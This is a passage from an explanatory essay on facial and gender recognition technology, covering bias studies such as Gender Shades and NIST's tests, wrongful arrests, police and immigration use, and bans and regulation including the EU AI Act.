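Google was the first of the large companies to act. In February 2020 it told developers that its Cloud Vision service would stop labelling people "man" or "woman" and use "person" instead. Its reason, that gender can't be inferred from appearance, was almost exactly the first claim in Keyes's essay, published two months earlier. IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software that June. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would withdraw gender, age and several other labels from its Face service, and existing customers lost them a year later. It made an exception for controlled uses such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

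Amazon kept gender classification in its Rekognition service, which labels a face "male" or "female" and gives a confidence score. Amazon states in its documentation that the label describes how a face looks, not the person's gender identity, and recommends against using it for decisions that affect someone's rights, privacy or access to services. Customers who followed this advice would not use the label to decide who can enter a bathroom.

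By 2026, automatic gender recognition (AGR) had lost some of its best-known sellers but become easier to get. Developers don't need to buy it from any of these companies, because DeepFace, a free software package, predicts gender from a photograph with a reported accuracy of about 97%. General AI models that describe pictures also routinely call people men and women, though nobody built them specifically to do so. The EU AI Act bans some software that infers race or sexual orientation from biometric data, but the ban doesn't cover gender.

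Some apps use faces to decide who may join. Tea, an American app on which women warn each other about men they have dated, required selfies to check that new users were women. In July 2025 hackers obtained about 72,000 of its images, including some 13,000 selfies and identity documents. An accurate gender check would not have prevented the breach, because the danger came from collecting the pictures.

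Giggle, an Australian social app for women, used software to check applicants' selfies, and in 2021 it admitted Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman. The app's founder later looked at her selfie, decided Tickle was a man and removed her. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled this unlawful indirect discrimination and awarded Tickle A$10,000. The company appealed. The software had classified Tickle as a woman, as she would have chosen, but this didn't help her because the dispute was over who counts as a woman.

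## How has the 2019 case against biased algorithms held up?

*Logic* published "Bodies" during an American dispute over facial recognition. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of Congress with mugshots, and got 28 false matches. In May 2019, three months before the issue came out, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police from using facial recognition. Amazon and Microsoft said in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, that they would not sell the technology to American police for the time being.

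Critics around 2019 argued that facial recognition software made more mistakes about some groups, that police would arrest innocent people because of it, and that an accurate version would give the state too much power. Better software has weakened the first argument, though less than its makers suggest, and has barely affected the other two.

### What the studies found

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested software that labels a face male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Light-skinned people made up 80% and 86% of the people in two standard collections of test photographs, so they built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type.

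No company's software got more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men wrong, but the error rate for darker-skinned women ran from 20.8% (Microsoft) to 34.7% (IBM). IBM's software mislabelled roughly 94 of 270 darker-skinned women and about one of 385 lighter-skinned men. The African portraits were often of lower quality, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at the South African ones alone. They found the same pattern in these portraits, which were sharp and included people of both skin types.

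The companies responded quickly. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. Amazon, which the first audit had not included, had an error rate of 31% for the same group.

Campaigners often cited *Gender Shades* as evidence against facial recognition, but it tested gender classification, and software can get a woman's gender wrong and still recognise her. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplied evidence on facial recognition itself in December 2019. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The government had collected these photographs as mugshots, from visa and immigration applications, and at border crossings.

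The rate of false negatives, in which an algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person, usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three. The rate of false positives, in which it matches photographs of two different people, often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On good photographs, West African, East African and East Asian people had the most false positives and Eastern Europeans the fewest. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. In American mugshots, the false positive rate was highest for American Indians.

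The gap was avoidable. Several Chinese algorithms had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, probably because their developers had trained them on more of those faces. Grother and colleagues could not detect any difference in false positives in search software from a few developers, including the French company Idemia.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) described a different problem, in software that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. The software ranked patients by predicting what their treatment would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But if two people have the same diabetes and heart disease, and one sees a specialist every month while the other can't get an appointment, the second costs less and is ranked as healthier. Black patients were more often in this position, and at any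 given score they were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software's designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. The software already predicted costs well, so greater accuracy would not have helped. When the researchers and the manufacturer had it predict a measure that combined cost with illness, the bias fell by 84%.

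### How a small error rate produces many wrong matches

Suppose police search 1.6 million mugshots for a burglar, using software that makes 3 false matches in every 100,000 comparisons, the overall rate used for the group comparisons in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. If the burglar's photo is among the mugshots, police can expect a list of the burglar and 48 innocent people (1.6 million × 0.00003), so each person on it has about a 2% chance of being the burglar. If the photo isn't there, everyone on the list is innocent.

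A stricter threshold removes most of these matches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives figures for the best system in NIST's tests with a gallery of this size. About one search in 300 produced a false match, and the system missed the right person about once in 2,000 searches. If the software compares the faces one pair at a time, this means roughly one false match in 480 million comparisons. (NIST cautions that some search software works differently, so the arithmetic is only a guide.)

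The argument over the ACLU's test also centred on the threshold. Amazon objected that the ACLU had left it at the default of 80%, when the company recommended 99% for police work. A higher setting would have removed many of the false matches, but an officer who never changed the default could have got results like the ACLU's.

In some investigations, police use no threshold. The software returns the 50 or so most similar faces, however poor the resemblance, and the result depends on the person who picks from them. Grother and colleagues point out that differences in the software's false positive rates are then irrelevant, because every search produces a full list.

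### Reform or refusal?

Reformers wanted to correct the software and regulate its use. IBM contributed *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of a million publicly available photographs annotated using ten coding schemes, which covered features such as skin colour, facial proportions, age and gender. Developers could use the annotations to check whether their training data represented the range of human faces. But the photographs came from Flickr, and NBC News soon reported that IBM had not asked the people in them for permission.

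Balancing a dataset is also harder than it sounds. One collection had equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but researchers later noticed that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame. According to the Federation of American Scientists, some experiments with balanced data still produced unequal results, and some with less balanced data did better.

Others thought better data would not solve the main problem. In *Biometric Aesthetics*, Heynen welcomes improvements but says he is not calling for "biometric reform". He compares IBM's dataset, *Diversity in Faces*, with the work of Francis Galton, the Victorian founder of eugenics, who overlaid photographs of people to reveal the face of a supposed type. Galton had chosen the people because they belonged to that type, so the result could only confirm his categories. Heynen sees the same circular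 reasoning in IBM's dataset, where annotators sorted people by common-sense ideas of gender and skin colour and the software would learn those ideas as facts. He also argues that the search for diversity adds to the industry's demand for data, and that facial recognition is inseparable from repressive surveillance.

The circularity argument works well against software that assigns people to categories, such as the gender recognition Keyes wanted to ban. It is weaker against facial recognition, which learns from pairs of photographs to tell whether two faces belong to the same person and needs no category for race or gender. Heynen blurs this distinction when he cites *Gender Shades* as a test of identifying people.

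His argument about surveillance applies to facial recognition, though he asserts it more than he demonstrates it. The clearest support comes from China, where the government uses facial recognition to watch Uyghurs. Fewer errors would make that surveillance more effective.

Refusal makes less sense for the hospital software. Hospitals still have to choose which patients get extra care, and staff choosing without the software could favour the same people. Finding the sickest patients is a good aim, and the researchers showed that a better measure would serve it. The case for refusal is strongest where the aim is objectionable, or where the people using the system can't be trusted with it.

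### The case for facial recognition

The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, argued that NIST's report showed the technology working "far more effectively" across groups than the press had suggested. According to Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face scan report*, a biometrics association argued that the algorithms with the largest gaps were so poor that nobody would buy them. This is a fair objection to averaging across all 189 algorithms, but Britain's police database, discussed below, shows that a customer can end up with a badly biased system.

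Defenders also cited results from real use. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy relies on figures from the US border agency, which used citizenship as a rough substitute for race and found that it had a "negligible" effect on accuracy. That is compatible with NIST's findings, because a border check mostly compares travellers with their own photographs. The usual error is therefore a false negative, and false negative rates vary little between groups, whereas a police search carries more risk of a false positive.

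Facial recognition has real benefits. New York's police made 2,878 arrests using it in their first five years with the technology, though this figure doesn't show how many suspects they would have caught anyway. American investigators use it to identify sexually exploited children. Licensing offices can search for someone applying under a second name, and banks can check that a customer is not an impostor. Police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children, though they told a court in 2018 that their system was about 2% accurate. An inaccurate system can evidently help when staff check its suggestions before acting on them.

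### What has better accuracy fixed?

In NIST's tests, the best systems' error rate fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025 for comparing two good photographs, and by a factor of five for searching mugshots. By 30 March 2026, the best system missed one in 500 true matches when comparing mugshots, at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million. With visa photographs and pictures from a kiosk camera, the miss rate rose to about one in 30. Stills from a shop's security camera are usually even harder to match.

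The gaps between groups remain large. The Federation of American Scientists calculated that, among the ten best systems in March 2025, false positives were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. In the top system, the false positive rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and one in 50 for West African women over 65. Small samples and mislabelled photographs may exaggerate such extremes, and one company's chief scientist puts the racial gap in practice at only about 1.5 times. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing narrowed their gaps by race, sex and age over successive versions of their systems, while SenseTime's grew.

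The claim that facial recognition doesn't work on dark-skinned people is therefore out of date, at least for good software and clear photographs. When the error rates for two groups are both tiny, a large ratio between them may not matter for unlocking a phone, but it matters much more in a search of millions of faces.

Police also don't necessarily have the best software. In December 2025 the British government published tests of the tool police used to search custody photographs in their national database. At one setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The *Guardian* reported that police chiefs had already raised the threshold for a match to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of getting fewer leads. The government said it had bought a replacement without significant bias.

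### Why do wrongful arrests continue?

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. In June, CBS News reported more than a dozen in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. Nobody knows the true figure, because police often don't have to tell defendants that they used the software.

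Most of these cases involved bad police work as well as a bad match. Detroit police searched with a still of a shoplifter whose face was in shadow, and the software suggested Robert Williams. They had no witness, so they showed the video to someone from the store's insurance company, who picked Williams out of a set of photographs. In another case, police steered an injured security guard towards identifying Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail. In New York, a victim picked Trevis Williams from a lineup, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described.

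A lineup is a poor check on a facial recognition match. The software has already picked out someone who looks like the culprit, so a witness can easily make the same mistake. A larger database makes this worse, because it is more likely to contain a close lookalike. Police need evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as phone records or an alibi.

Making facial recognition more accurate for Black faces would not have protected everyone. In July 2025, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, a white grandmother, at gunpoint while she was babysitting. Facial recognition had wrongly linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reported in September 2026 that she was suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10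 million.

Courts have begun to respond. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue the detective who had him arrested for cheque fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the lawsuit, the detective's department already had a policy of treating face recognition matches only as leads. Such a policy does little unless officers face consequences for ignoring it.

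### Who uses it now?

About one in ten American police departments uses facial recognition. Its use has grown fastest in immigration enforcement. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) describes Mobile Fortify, an app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use to photograph people on the street and search for their faces in government records. ICE doesn't have to let people refuse, and it keeps each photograph for 15 years. One American citizen claims in a Minnesota lawsuit that agents detained him after repeatedly trying to scan his face. Since 26 December 2025, the border agency has also been able to photograph all foreigners entering and leaving the country.

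A wrong match could lead ICE to detain a citizen. Immigrants without papers have more to fear from a correct match, which better software makes more likely.

British police make more use of live facial recognition, in which cameras scan the faces of everyone who walks past and software checks them against a list of wanted people. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests. They counted ten false alerts, about one for every 300,000 faces. Eight of the ten involved Black people, a worrying share but a very small sample. With so few errors, much of the criticism about mistakes no longer applies, but the objection remains that police checked the faces of millions of people they had no reason to suspect. In January 2026 the government announced that the number of camera vans in England and Wales would rise from 10 to 50.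 Britain had no law written specifically for the technology, and ministers had begun consulting on one only the month before.

### Bans, reversals and the EU AI Act

Boston followed San Francisco in banning police use of facial recognition, and Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using it in public places. Virginia stopped local police from using it in 2021 but allowed it again in 2022. New Orleans banned it in 2020 but permitted it for violent crimes two years later. The *Washington Post* then found that the city's police had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network, which the new rules didn't allow. San Francisco's ban survives, though its police have asked other agencies to run searches for them.

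States have more often set conditions on facial recognition. Maryland limits police searches to serious crimes and requires prosecutors to tell the defence about the searches. Montana and Utah require a warrant. Congress has passed no general law on the subject.

The EU AI Act combines bans with regulation. Since 2 February 2025, it has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent attack, or find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. Even then, a national law must permit it, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use. The Act also bans companies from building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet.

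The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover searches of recorded images, the kind of search behind the American wrongful arrests. Two trained people will normally have to confirm a match, and police may not make a decision that harms someone based on the match alone. Police will also need authorisation for many searches, but not for the initial identification of a suspect, which is where most of the American cases went wrong. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, only national law and older EU data protection rules govern how European police use these matches.
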